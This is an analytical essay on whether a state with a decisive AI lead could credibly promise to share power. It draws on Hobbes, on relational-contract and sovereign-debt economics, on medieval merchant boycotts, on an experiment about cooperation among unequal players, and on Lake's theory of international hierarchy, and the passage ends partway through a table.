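# Binding a Hegemon When No Authority Stands Above It

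## What would it mean to bind a state that nobody can compel?

States make promises to one another although no court or police force above them can enforce those promises. Usually the injured party or its friends can enforce them instead, and a state that breaks its word can expect them to respond. This is harder with a hegemon, or dominant state, which is so much stronger than the others that none of them alone can force it to do anything important. Political philosophers have asked for centuries whether a supreme power can bind itself, and scholars of international relations have asked the same question about the order that the United States built after 1945. Writers on AI policy now ask it too, because they expect that one country may get far ahead in AI and that the others will have to decide whether to let it.

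In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described the bargain that such a country might offer. He expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and they would accept a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, and American military power ultimately backed the arrangement.

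America's power can hold its rivals to their half of the bargain, but it is much less clear what holds America to its own. In Aschenbrenner's account, the rivals would sign because they have lost and have no better option, and America would offer the deal to avoid a last desperate attack on its AI projects. But America loses that reason once the danger of attack has passed. Aschenbrenner also thinks that anyone who holds such power will find it hard to resist using it, and he puts his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the American constitution.

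Even a sincere promise like this is time inconsistent, meaning it is worth making now but will not be worth keeping later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that, before anyone knows who will win, a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything. The favourite can reason the same way about a guaranteed 80%, so both sides gain by agreeing in advance that the winner will share.

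The value of a share can be modelled roughly as its square root, a common way to represent diminishing returns. The favourite gets √0.8 ≈ 0.89 from a guaranteed 80% share, and 0.80 from gambling on an 80% chance of the whole. The underdog gets √0.2 ≈ 0.45 from its guarantee and 0.20 from the gamble, so both should sign. But once the favourite has won the race, it gets 0.89 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it takes everything.

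The first half of this argument depends on the square root or something like it, because a state that values total control far above the sum of its parts would rather gamble than sign. The second half assumes only that the winner prefers more to less and has nothing to fear. Such a winner has a reason to renege, which means to break a promise once keeping it has become the worse choice.

Weaker states can see this coming, so a hegemon would be safer if it could bind itself. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) starts from the political scientist James Fearon's puzzle about why rational states fight. If one state has an 80% chance of winning a war, the other could hand over about 80% of the spoils and spare both the fighting. One reason such settlements fail is that the stronger side cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Delaney thinks rivals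 would find a foreign superintelligence quite attractive if its owner could guarantee to share the abundance and leave them alone. Without that guarantee, they may have a self-interested reason to attack before the lead becomes decisive.

### Terms

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a commitment as a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future. A state's commitment is credible if its adversaries believe the state will uphold it. Game theorists also require that the adversaries believe this because upholding the pledge will be the rational choice when the time comes.

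Two arrangements can make keeping a promise the rational choice. One is enforcement by a third party strong enough to compel performance, as a court does for a commercial contract. The other is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Since a hegemon has no third party above it, binding it depends mostly on self-enforcement, which requires leverage. Leverage is what the stronger party would lose, in cooperation withdrawn or harm suffered, if it broke its promise. That loss depends on its outside option, meaning what it can get without the agreement by supplying itself, dealing with others or using force. For example, a dominant state that buys its chips from a weaker one could lose that supply if it broke a treaty between them. If it learns to make the chips at home, the weaker state's leverage shrinks even though the treaty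 hasn't changed.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. This is a good deal more than hegemony. Weaker states can still hurt an ordinary hegemon by joining together, or by refusing it things that it wants, whereas a state with a decisive strategic advantage has by definition escaped both dangers. (Researchers disagree on whether AI could give any state such a lead.)

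What the leader promises to share also varies. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen (2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes what the recipient can do to the giver. Sharing money or monitored access to AI models is benefit-sharing, while sharing the weights of a frontier model (the learned numbers that make it work), offensive weapons, or a veto over how the leader uses its AI is power-sharing. Justen admits that the line is blurry, because a large enough irrevocable gift of money starts to confer power too.

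### Hobbes on the sovereign who binds himself

The strongest reason to think that a hegemon's promise is empty comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 26, Hobbes argues that a sovereign, the person or assembly that makes the laws of a commonwealth, is not subject to those laws. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free. Hobbes concludes that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release.

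One might reply that the sovereign needs a judge above him. In chapter 29 Hobbes turns this into a regress. A judge with power to punish the sovereign would simply be a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, and so on without end. (He does allow that sovereigns remain subject to the laws of nature, which no human can repeal. That gives them a duty, but it gives their subjects no way to enforce it.)

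The argument may also apply to treaties in practice, though on its face it does not. A hegemon that signs a treaty binds itself to another state, and formally only that state can release it. But if the hegemon decides for itself what the treaty means and whether it has complied, and the other state can do nothing about those decisions, the hegemon can in effect release itself, like a legislator who can repeal a law he passed against himself.

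The order in which the parties perform makes the problem worse. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers two parties who agree to perform at different times, with no common power over them. He argues that whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy, because he has no assurance that the other will follow. Words are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice without the fear of some coercive power. In the AI bargain, the weaker states go first. They stop racing, or refrain from sabotage, while racing or sabotage could still make a difference. The leader is supposed to keep its side of the bargain later, after their restraint has helped it become stronger.

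Yet Hobbes offers a way out in the same chapter, where he writes that the bonds of contract get their strength from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". The argument of chapter 26 shows only that a sovereign can release himself from an obligation, because he can repeal a law at will. It doesn't show that he can escape the consequences of breaking a promise, which depend on how others react.

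In chapter 29, Hobbes says that some kings accept a crown with less power than they need and hope to recover the rest at their pleasure. He thinks they reason badly, because foreign states will support the people who hold such kings to their promises. One of his examples is William the Conqueror, who swore on taking the English throne not to infringe the liberty of the Church. When Henry II quarrelled with the Church a century later, Archbishop Thomas Becket had the Pope behind him. Another is William Rufus, who strengthened the barons in return for their help in taking the succession from his elder brother. Those barons' successors rebelled against King John with French support. Hobbes lists these cases among the diseases of a commonwealth, but they are also evidence that promises can bind a sovereign who answers to no court, provided that someone abroad is strong enough to back the people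 to whom he made them.

That proviso is the weak point for a state far ahead in AI. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes assumes that without government the weakest man can still kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others, so everyone has someone to fear. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have anyone to fear, while the others still would.

### Three meanings of "bound"

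People who say that a state is bound by its promise may mean that it cannot break the promise, that breaking it would do the state too much harm, or that the state does not want to break it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The most ambitious way to bind such a state is to make the abuse of its power impossible. Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for an action taken now that makes a later abuse impossible or extremely difficult. Their main example is a state that builds only AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower other countries, or that refuse to use those abilities even when ordered to by their operator. Hobbes's argument applies here in a practical form, because a state that can build such a system can perhaps build another one without the restriction. Hobbes describes an ancient attempt at the same thing. The Athenians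 made it a capital offence to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis, but Solon had a rumour spread that he was mad and then proposed it in verse. Most barriers that a state puts up against itself are like this to some degree. Somebody can find a way round them, so they make abuse harder rather than impossible, and their value depends on how long that takes and who could intervene in the meantime.

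In the earlier bargain, the winner owes the loser a fifth of everything. A winner that reneges keeps the whole, less whatever the others can destroy or withhold, so it does better to keep its promise if that loss would be more than a fifth of the whole. This holds however the winner values each further slice, so the square root doesn't affect the result. More generally, a promise to hand over a share *s* needs leverage of at least *s*, where leverage is the share that others can destroy or withhold. If leverage is close to zero, so is the largest promise that others can count on. This calculation covers a single decision and leaves out later dealings between the parties, which can add a great deal to what a promise-breaker stands to lose.

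Patell and Guest doubt that the usual penalties for breaking a promise would grow large enough to bind a hegemon. Sums of money that look enormous today may look trivial after an AI-driven boom. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments punish one another through later dealings, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. They think some penalty would remain, since a country may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that it would probably be too small to make a promise credible by itself.

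This last motive belongs with the third meaning, in which the state could break its promise with little consequence but does not want to. David Hume thought that creatures too weak to make their resentment felt could hope for gentle treatment from us but not for justice, and weak states facing one that nobody can punish would be in much the same position. The powerful state's goodwill may well be real, but others have to predict it years ahead, under conditions that no government has yet experienced. Patell and Guest point out that officials change, and that the same officials may want different things once dominance comes within reach. Sacrifices made to show restraint do not settle the matter either, because an aggressive state on its way to dominance gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, and so would willingly make the same sacrifices while it waits.

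### The suspicion

This suggests the hypothesis that every known way of binding the strong depends on someone being able to hurt them. That might be a rival army, a supplier, a coalition of small states, or people inside the dominant state who can remove its leaders. If the hypothesis is right, a promise to share power after gaining a decisive advantage is only as reliable as the power others still hold when the time comes to keep it. A counterexample would be a state that kept a promise that required sacrifice, even though nobody could hurt it for breaking the promise, and did so for a more dependable reason than a passing feeling of generosity.

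In an August 2024 post, Justen listed ordinary ways the United States could make a promise to share AI's benefits believable: a record of honouring commitments, international inspection, mutual evaluation, treaties ratified by Congress, implementation in small reversible steps, and penalties fixed in advance, perhaps with valuable assets in escrow (held by a neutral party until both sides have met their obligations). He warned that these tools may stop working late in the development of AI, because the leading state could break nearly all its commitments with few consequences. He gave speculative examples of what might put it in that position: new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth, or immunity to nuclear strikes. He left it to others to work out how a state could stay credible as it nears a decisive advantage.

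Nearly every item on his list depends on the same condition. A good record matters to a state that will want more agreements later. Inspectors can report a breach, but somebody else has to respond to it. Reversible steps protect China in his example because it halts its AI programme without dismantling it and can restart if America cheats. That protection lasts only while restarting would still let China catch up. Escrow needs a holder whom the leader cannot rob. Ratification by Congress is the exception, because any pressure it creates comes from inside the country.

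Justen also noticed that other governments may refuse deals they would otherwise like if they believe America could soon break its word without consequences, whether or not the advantage is real. But beliefs can also help. Patell and Guest find credible restraint hard to achieve when everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming new capabilities. They are more hopeful when, as is more likely, rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America will get one, and whether it would use one against them. Those rivals need only enough confidence in America's promise to make waiting look better than war, and if they expect to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then.

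## When does an agreement between unequal parties enforce itself?

Most promises between states run for years, so a state that breaks one loses what the others would have kept doing for it. Economists have worked out how large a promise the threat of this loss can support, mainly by studying firms, which rely on it more than one might expect even though they can go to court. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson 2010) recounts what the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay observed among American businesses in the early 1960s. A buyer would send an order with its own legal terms printed on the back, the supplier would accept it on a form with different terms, and neither would try to reconcile the two. They expected to do so much business together that they would work something out if either was unhappy. One purchasing agent told Macaulay that "one doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay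 in business".

### From Telser to Levin

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) stated the basic rule that each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Present value is the sum of future gains, with later gains counted for less. When Telser later presented the theory in a book, he opened the chapter with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler ought not to keep faith when it would be against his interest and the reasons for his promise no longer exist. A self-enforcing agreement can survive even among people who follow this advice, as long as the reasons for the promise last.

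Hobbes's regress of judges also has to stop at a self-enforcing agreement. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, writes that at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement. Courts look like an exception only because economists usually leave out the reasons judges and police have for doing their jobs.

*The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (Bull, 1987) applied the idea to employment. An employer often can't prove in court how well somebody worked, so a promise to reward good work is only as reliable as the employer's reasons for keeping it. In a worker's last year before retirement, the employer has no future with that worker to lose, and so would cheat. Expecting this, the worker has less reason to work hard the year before, and by the same reasoning the arrangement unravels back to the first day. Bull's solution was reputation inside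 the firm. If younger workers learn how the firm treats older ones, it never reaches a last period in which it can cheat without consequence. An agreement with a hegemon would unravel in the same way if everybody knew the date after which the hegemon would no longer need the others.

MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, worked out every self-enforcing agreement possible between one firm and one worker. An agreement can enforce itself only if the two gain enough by staying together rather than parting. If they do, any division of this surplus can be self-enforcing, so a lopsided agreement can be as stable as an even one.

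The form of the agreement depends on how the surplus is divided. A worker who gets most of it stays honest for fear of losing a good job. If the firm gets most of it, the firm can credibly promise to pay a bonus after the work is done, because it would lose a profitable relationship by not paying. The party that performs last needs to have a lot to lose. In the AI bargain, that party is the leading state, so the weaker states have an odd interest in letting it keep a large share of the gains that depend on them.

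Jonathan Levin gave the theory its standard general form in 2003. In words, the temptation to renege may not exceed the discounted value of the future surplus over the parties' outside options. For a relationship that stays the same from one period to the next, this becomes:

*R* ≤ *δ*(*S* − *S*₀) / (1 − *δ*)

Here *R* is what the parties together could gain by reneging today, *S* is their joint payoff per period if they continue, and *S*₀ is their joint payoff if they part. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party puts on the next period relative to the present one. Dividing by 1 − *δ* adds up all the periods to come. With *δ* = 0.9, for example, losing 1 in every period from the next one on is as bad as losing 9 today.

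The condition for self-enforcement uses joint payoffs because the parties can transfer money to each other. Malcomson explains that a buyer who expects to profit from the relationship will pay a bonus to protect it, and the bonus gives the supplier a reason to perform. Both parties' gains therefore help sustain the agreement.

### A worked case

A simple repeated game can represent the hegemon's side of an agreement. Suppose the hegemon gets a benefit *b* in each period from the others' cooperation, such as supplies, trade, bases or restraint, and in return transfers something worth *s* to them. If it reneges, it keeps the whole of *b* for that period, because the others have already done their part. They then stop cooperating for good, and in every later period the hegemon gets its outside option *v*, less any harm *k* that they can inflict.

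If it keeps its word, the hegemon receives (*b* − *s*) / (1 − *δ*) in present value. If it reneges, it receives *b* + *δ*(*v* − *k*) / (1 − *δ*). Requiring the first amount to be at least as large as the second, and multiplying through by 1 − *δ*, gives the condition for keeping its word:

*s* ≤ *δ*(*b* − *v* + *k*)

The part in brackets is the others' leverage. The table takes *δ* = 0.9 and *b* = 10.

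| What the hegemon would get without the others (*v*) | Harm they could inflict (*k*) | Largest transfer it would keep making (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.7 |

In the top row, a hegemon that hands over 5.4 keeps 4.6 in every period, which has a present value of 46. Reneging would bring it 10 at once and 4 per period afterwards, which also has a present value of 46. If the transfer were any larger, the hegemon would renege.

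The hegemon's size doesn't appear in the condition. Suppose its own economy brings it another 1,000 per period whether or not anybody cooperates. Then *b* is 1,010 and *v* is 1,004, but the difference is still 6, so it will still keep a promise to hand over 5.4. A state can be hundreds of times richer than its partners and remain bound to them if they supply something it cannot get elsewhere. But if its outside option, not counting the extra 1,000, rises from 4 to 10, it no longer gains anything from cooperating and its promise becomes worthless, even if the gap in wealth hasn't changed.

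A very rich state may hardly notice a loss of 6. If it makes the transfer in the same currency, it will hardly notice that either, and the comparison comes out as before. The problem arises when the state has promised something it still values at any level of wealth, such as a say over how it uses its power. Giving that up remains a serious loss as the state grows richer, even though it cares less about what the others can withhold.

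The dominant state's outside option, *v*, may also include annexation or conquest. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year exclusive agreement with Fisher Body, which made bodies for its cars at cost plus 17.6%. According to Malcomson, the arrangement worked well until 1924. By then General Motors was buying far more bodies and found the mark-up a burden, and Fisher refused to build a plant next to the Buick assembly works in Flint. General Motors took Fisher over to end the problem. The economist Benjamin Klein thinks the investments needed had become too large for a self-enforcing agreement to support, though other scholars dispute his reading. A dominant state that could similarly take over its supplier would have a high *v* even if it couldn't make the goods itself.

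### What the condition assumes

The worked case assumes that *b*, *v* and *k* are constant and known to everyone, so it leaves out any expectation that the hegemon will soon be stronger. It also assumes that no one knows which period will be the last, that the weaker states gain from the agreement, and that they notice a breach after one period and then stop cooperating permanently.

Slow or patchy detection weakens the agreement, but in the three cases here it does less damage than raising *v* from 4 to 9. The largest transfer in the top row would fall from 5.4 to about 4.4 if the others needed three periods to notice and react to a breach, to about 4.9 if they noticed each breach only half the time, and to about 2.8 if they noticed one breach in ten. When *v* reaches 10 and *k* is zero, even perfect inspection would not help, because the hegemon would lose nothing if caught.

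Meeting the condition does not guarantee an agreement either. MacLeod and Malcomson found that the job market in their model could settle at a point where firms had vacancies and workers had no jobs. Both would have gained from a match, but neither believed that the other would keep its part. States that distrust each other can presumably get stuck in the same way, even when a promise between them would hold.

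The timing of the transfers also matters. In the top row, the present value of everything the hegemon still owes cannot exceed 54 under any schedule, because that is what it would lose by being cut off (6 per period, starting next period). The hegemon could hand over nearly 10 now if it owed a little less in each later period, but it could not pay nothing now and credibly promise more than 54 later.

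Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proved a general result for a model in which one party can renege on the current agreement and the other cannot. Every efficient self-enforcing sequence of agreements reaches, after a finite time, a point from which the party that can renege gets the best terms any such sequence could give it. Thomas and Worrall (2014), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information*, compare these rising rewards to a growing carrot for sticking to the contract. If the hegemon is the party that can renege, it should transfer the most at the start and less over time.

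### Can a good reputation replace leverage?

A state that cheats one partner may lose the trust of others, so a hegemon might keep its word even to states that cannot retaliate, just to protect its reputation. Economists have tested this idea most thoroughly on government debt. A government that defaults on foreign loans usually has few assets abroad that its creditors can seize, yet governments often repay. The usual explanation, which Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz modeled formally in 1981, was that defaulters lose their reputation and cannot borrow again.

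Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, proved that under fairly general conditions, the need to borrow again is not enough to make a small country repay its debts. Suppose a country owes $100 million. After a good harvest it is due to repay $10 million, and it expects to borrow $10 million again after the next bad one. It could instead default, deposit the $10 million in a foreign bank, and withdraw it with interest when the bad harvest comes. It would be as well protected against bad harvests as before, and would owe nothing.

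Bulow and Rogoff show that under any loan agreement that rests on reputation alone, the country can at some point gain by defaulting. That point comes when its debt is as large as it will ever be relative to the value of its future income. From then on, the country can use the money it would have paid its creditors to buy insurance in advance. The insurance pays out under the same conditions as the old lenders would have, and the country has money left over. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't make the loan.

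The proof assumes nothing about the country's tastes except that it prefers more to less. It does assume that the country can hold assets abroad, can buy insurance indexed to roughly the same misfortunes, and is too small to affect world interest rates. The last assumption may not hold for a hegemon.

Bulow and Rogoff then assume that creditors can penalize a country that defaults, for instance by obstructing its trade. Lending becomes possible again, but the debt can be no larger than the present value of the penalties, which is the same kind of limit as the 54 in the worked case. They apply this limit to wider reputations as well. If a default made other states so suspicious that a trade war broke out, that threat could support lending only up to the amount the trade war would cost the defaulter. They accept that reputation matters in international relations, but argue that a reputation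 for repaying loans is not enough by itself to make a borrower repay when it can get the same service from someone else.

Some historical evidence also supported them. Research by Barry Eichengreen and by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton had found that poorer countries' access to credit depended on their trade and national income, but apparently not on whether they had repaid in the past.

Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, objected that Bulow and Rogoff's argument still relies on legal enforcement to protect the defaulter. It assumes that the law in the foreign bank's country will make the bank repay the defaulter's deposit. If nobody can enforce anything, the bank might keep the money.

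Kletzer and Wright built a model in which every payment by either side is voluntary. A borrower whose income rises and falls deals with lenders whose incomes are steady. If she fails to pay, her lender stops lending until she makes a payment large enough to give him all the gain from starting again. The punishment may last only one period, but it leaves her as badly off as permanent exclusion would. If a new lender steps in meanwhile, her old lender waits until she is due to repay the newcomer and then offers to take her back for a smaller payment. She accepts and cheats the newcomer. Potential lenders can foresee this, so nobody lends to a defaulter. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheating the cheater" and prove that it can sustain lending without outside enforcement.

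In the worked case, the other states punish a breach by refusing to cooperate ever again. But if they would gain from resuming cooperation, they might be tempted to forgive, and a hegemon that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Kletzer and Wright's punishment also fixes this weakness. It lets cooperation resume quite soon, because the cheater must first give up what it would gain from being let back in.

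Kletzer and Wright's reply is little help against a self-sufficient hegemon. In their model the borrower cannot store her income, so without a lender she cannot protect herself against a bad year. If she could store it, exclusion would be a weaker threat. Both sides of the dispute therefore make enforcement depend on the promise-breaker losing something it cannot replace. They disagree about whether a defaulting country could find a replacement for its lenders in a world without courts.

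### How medieval merchants restrained stronger rulers

So far "the others" have acted as one party, but a hegemon usually deals with many states and may be able to cheat them one at a time. Medieval rulers were in this position with foreign merchants. A ruler could promise to protect them and then rob them once they arrived, or let his subjects do so. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds made it possible for merchants to trust such rulers. Avner Greif develops the argument in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

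Greif and his co-authors show that once trade has grown to its most productive level, a merchant cannot deter a ruler from robbing him by threatening to stay away and take his future taxes with him. By then the ruler has so many merchants that one more adds almost nothing to his revenue, so he can seize more from a single merchant than he would lose in taxes.

Suppose a hundred merchants each bring goods worth 10, and their trade as a whole is worth 2,000 to the ruler in future taxes. If the other ninety-nine keep coming, the hundredth adds only 1 to those taxes, so the ruler gains 10 by robbing him and loses 1. If all hundred would leave in response, the ruler would gain 10 and lose 2,000, so he leaves even the least important merchant alone. He wouldn't rob everybody at once either, since he would gain 1,000 and lose 2,000.

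So the merchants had to act together, which was difficult for two reasons. News travelled slowly and people disagreed about what counted as a breach, so somebody had to decide when a boycott was on. Merchants were also tempted to break the boycott, because once most of them had left, the few who stayed became valuable to the ruler. He then had a good reason to treat them well, so they could believe his promises because his cheating had driven the others away. Greif's chapter therefore concludes that guilds had to be able to punish their own members. A guild with exclusive trading rights at home could threaten to take those rights away from a merchant who broke the boycott.

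The best evidence comes from Bruges. In 1280 the German merchants there, together with most of the other foreign traders, moved their business to Aardenburg after years of abuse. They returned after two years of negotiation produced a new agreement. Bruges then ignored its agreement with the Germans while respecting the rights of other foreign merchants, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards. The Kontor, the Germans' organisation in Bruges, represented only the merchants present in the city and had no power over German merchants at home, who might come to trade during a boycott.

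The German towns fixed this within a few years. In 1284 they put an embargo on Norway, where people had attacked and plundered a German ship, and posted vessels in the Danish straits to stop food smugglers. Norway suffered a famine and had to make amends. Merchants from Bremen had refused to join the embargo, so the other towns shut them out of every Kontor. When the Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time without the other nations, the city gave way and kept its word, and trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years. In 1358, facing another boycott, Bruges tried to split the Germans by offering Cologne special privileges. Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

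A lot else changed between 1280 and 1307, so the improvement in Bruges's behaviour doesn't prove much by itself. The years after 1282 provide better evidence, because the city then treated organised merchants well and disorganised ones badly.

Some boycotts won a promise but did not ensure that it was kept. The ruler of Tabriz, on the route from the Black Sea to Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later he offered compensation and good treatment, and the traders went back. Many were then robbed and killed, with losses of 200,000 lire. A later ruler invited the Italians to return, but he could not give them the guarantees they wanted, so they stayed away even though both sides would have liked to resume trade.

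Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of the theory. They argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need an internal way to punish members who broke a boycott. This would help small states facing a hegemon, since an alliance can refuse a new member more easily than it can punish an old one. The merchants still have to coordinate on either account.

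Greif and his co-authors leave military retaliation out of their model. In this period fortifications generally gave defenders the advantage, and attacking a distant port was expensive and risky. In the terms of the worked case, *k* was close to zero. Merchants who could not use force against a ruler on his own ground still restrained him by refusing to come. This counts against the suspicion that the strong keep their promises only to those who can hurt them by force, but it fits well with a broader version in which hurting them includes taking one's business elsewhere.

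The merchants' guilds were based outside the ruler's territory, where he could not arrest their officers or dictate their decisions. He could try to bribe members, as Bruges did, but he could not stop the boycott. A hegemon's partners might lack this advantage, because a state with worldwide reach might be able both to bribe members and to stop a boycott.

### An experiment with unequal players

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) combines a mathematical model with an experiment to find out how unequal players can be and still cooperate. In each round of the game, each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the total equally among all players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but in any single round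 each player would earn more by contributing nothing. After each round, another follows with probability *δ*, which serves as the discount factor.

Hauser and colleagues prove exactly when full cooperation can last. For two players with endowments *e*₁ and *e*₂ and productivities *r*₁ and *r*₂ (each between 1 and 2), player 1 will go on contributing only if:

*δ* × (*r*₂ / 2) × *e*₂ ≥ (1 − *r*₁ / 2) × *e*₁

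The left side is the benefit that player 1 gets from player 2's contribution, weighted by the chance of another round. The right side is what player 1 saves by holding back its own contribution. A matching condition applies to player 2. Both conditions again compare leverage with the temptation to renege.

If both players have a productivity of 1.6 and *δ* is 0.9, cooperation can survive until one of them holds about 78% of the total endowment. Beyond that, the poorer player has too little left to withhold. Hauser and colleagues prove that in any game of this type, cooperation becomes impossible once one player's share passes some threshold below 100%. This is consistent with the earlier finding that inequality by itself is harmless. Here the players divide a fixed total and can withhold only their contributions, so giving more to one player takes leverage away from the other.

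For the experiment, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They matched them in pairs and assigned each pair at random to one of five treatments:

- the players were equal in both endowment and productivity
- only their endowments differed
- only their productivities differed
- the more productive player had the larger endowment ("aligned" inequality)
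- the less productive player had the larger endowment ("misaligned" inequality)

Productivity was 1.6 for both players when it was equal, and 1.9 and 1.3 when it was not. The larger endowment was three times the smaller one. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and each round after that had a 50% chance of happening, so nobody could plan to cheat in a known last round. Between 39 and 42 pairs completed each treatment. Participants received $1 for taking part and earned an average bonus of $1.70.

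Pairs with aligned inequality produced the largest surplus of all five treatments. Most of the richer players in these pairs contributed the same share of their endowment as their partner, even when this meant contributing three times as much. With misaligned inequality, people contributed substantially less and cooperation broke down quickly. The richer player often matched only the absolute amount the poorer one contributed.

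The condition above accounts for this difference. With endowments of 3 and 1, the richer player in the aligned case gets back 95% of whatever it contributes, so it loses only 0.15 per round by contributing everything and gains 0.65 from the other player's contribution. In the misaligned case it gets back only 65%, so it loses 1.05 and gains 0.95, which leaves it worse off even if it cares about the future as much as the present. The poorer player can withhold a larger benefit in the misaligned case, but cooperation still fails because the richer player loses seven times as much by keeping its promise.

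Even with little leverage, a weak party may be able to hold a strong one to a promise that is easy to keep. A state choosing what to ask of a hegemon could therefore look for concessions that would help it much more than they would burden the hegemon.

The participants were anonymous strangers playing for a few dollars. They could not rob each other, leave for another partner or grow stronger between rounds, all of which governments can do. So the experiment is better evidence that people respond to this kind of incentive than of how much inequality an agreement between states could withstand.

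## Why would a dominant state limit itself in return for obedience?

Much of what a hegemon gets from weaker states is obedience. They host its troops, stay out of rival alliances and tie their currencies to its own. Forcing them to do all this would be very expensive. In the American political scientist David Lake's theory of international politics, dominant states often hold real authority over others, and in return they keep order and limit what they demand.

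Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, argues that one state can have authority over another even though the world has no government. Scholars of international relations usually assume that the lack of a world government rules this out. Lake argues that they overlook authority between states because they imagine that authority always comes with a legal office. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, went from film actor to Governor of California by winning a recall election that the state's constitution allowed. No law could put one country in charge of another in this way.

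But authority can also grow out of an exchange, and Lake calls this kind relational. The dominant state provides order, by which he means that people are fairly safe from violence, can keep their property and can expect others to keep their promises. If this order is worth enough to a weaker state, its citizens come to accept that the dominant state has a right to make the demands needed to maintain that order, and that they have a duty to comply. Coercion involves no such duty. A robber's victim hands over his wallet without thinking he ought to, and will keep it if he can get away.

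Authority of this kind comes in degrees. A state may accept a dominant state's right to bar it from rival alliances but not a right to order it into a war. Lake measures hierarchy by how many of a subordinate state's actions the dominant state can rightfully regulate. Full sovereignty is at one end of the scale and empire at the other, with spheres of influence and protectorates in between. Aschenbrenner's proposed AI bargain would fall somewhere in the middle, since the leader would regulate other countries' weapons and AI projects but promise to stay out of the rest of their affairs.

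### What the dominant state has to do

A dominant state has to defend its subordinates often enough that they expect to gain from the relationship. Lake argues that if it failed to defend them, they would stop treating its commands as legitimate. But it has a reason not to promise to defend them every time, since a subordinate with an unconditional guarantee might pick fights.

Economic order works in a similar way. After 1945 the main countries of Western Europe fixed their currencies to the dollar, which gave Washington great influence over their monetary policy. By 1975 the United States had abandoned this system, largely for domestic reasons, and Lake finds that its economic authority over Western Europe had gone too. (Fixed exchange rates are part of how he measures that authority, so ending them lowers his measure automatically.)

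A dominant state also has to discipline its subordinates. Their neighbours feel safer when it does, and often support the punishment. In 1964, for example, the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas, voted for mandatory trade sanctions on Cuba. However, some of the states that Lake counts as disciplined had only threatened to leave America's "informal empire". If a dominant state punishes those who leave, it helps deprive its subordinates of a good outside option, and their consent means less.

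Subordinates also need some assurance that the dominant state will not abuse the authority they give it. Any government that hosts foreign troops, for example, risks being drawn into a war it could have avoided. When the United States fought Iraq from Saudi territory in 1991, it made Saudi Arabia a target for retaliation.

In Lake's theory, subordinates are protected because they can withdraw their consent. Authority is "conferred by the ruled, not claimed by the ruler", and it comes from the subordinates as a group. A dominant state can reassure them by asking for their approval through multilateral bodies before it uses force. Lake thinks the United States weakened its authority in 2003 by invading Iraq without the backing of lesser states.

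Subordinate states can also side with the dominant state against one of their own. Medieval merchants protected each other because all of them would leave if a ruler robbed one of them, but most of Latin America joined the United States in isolating Cuba. Lake observes that a dominant state can remain legitimate in a region even when most people in one country reject it, because the other countries still support it.

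Group approval can also come too late to restrain a dominant state. In 1965 American troops landed in the Dominican Republic to keep left-wing forces from taking power, and the OAS did not set up a joint peace force until days after the invasion had begun. The mission later came under Brazilian command, but the Latin American contingent never reached 14% of the size of the American one. Lake himself describes the OAS as largely an instrument of the United States.

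### Measuring authority

Lake measured American authority over other countries from 1950 to 2000 with four indicators.

| Indicator | How Lake scores it | Highest in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops | Troops in the country relative to its population | Panama |
| Lack of independent alliances | 1 divided by the number of allies it doesn't share with the United States, counting the country itself as one; 0 if it is not a US ally | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
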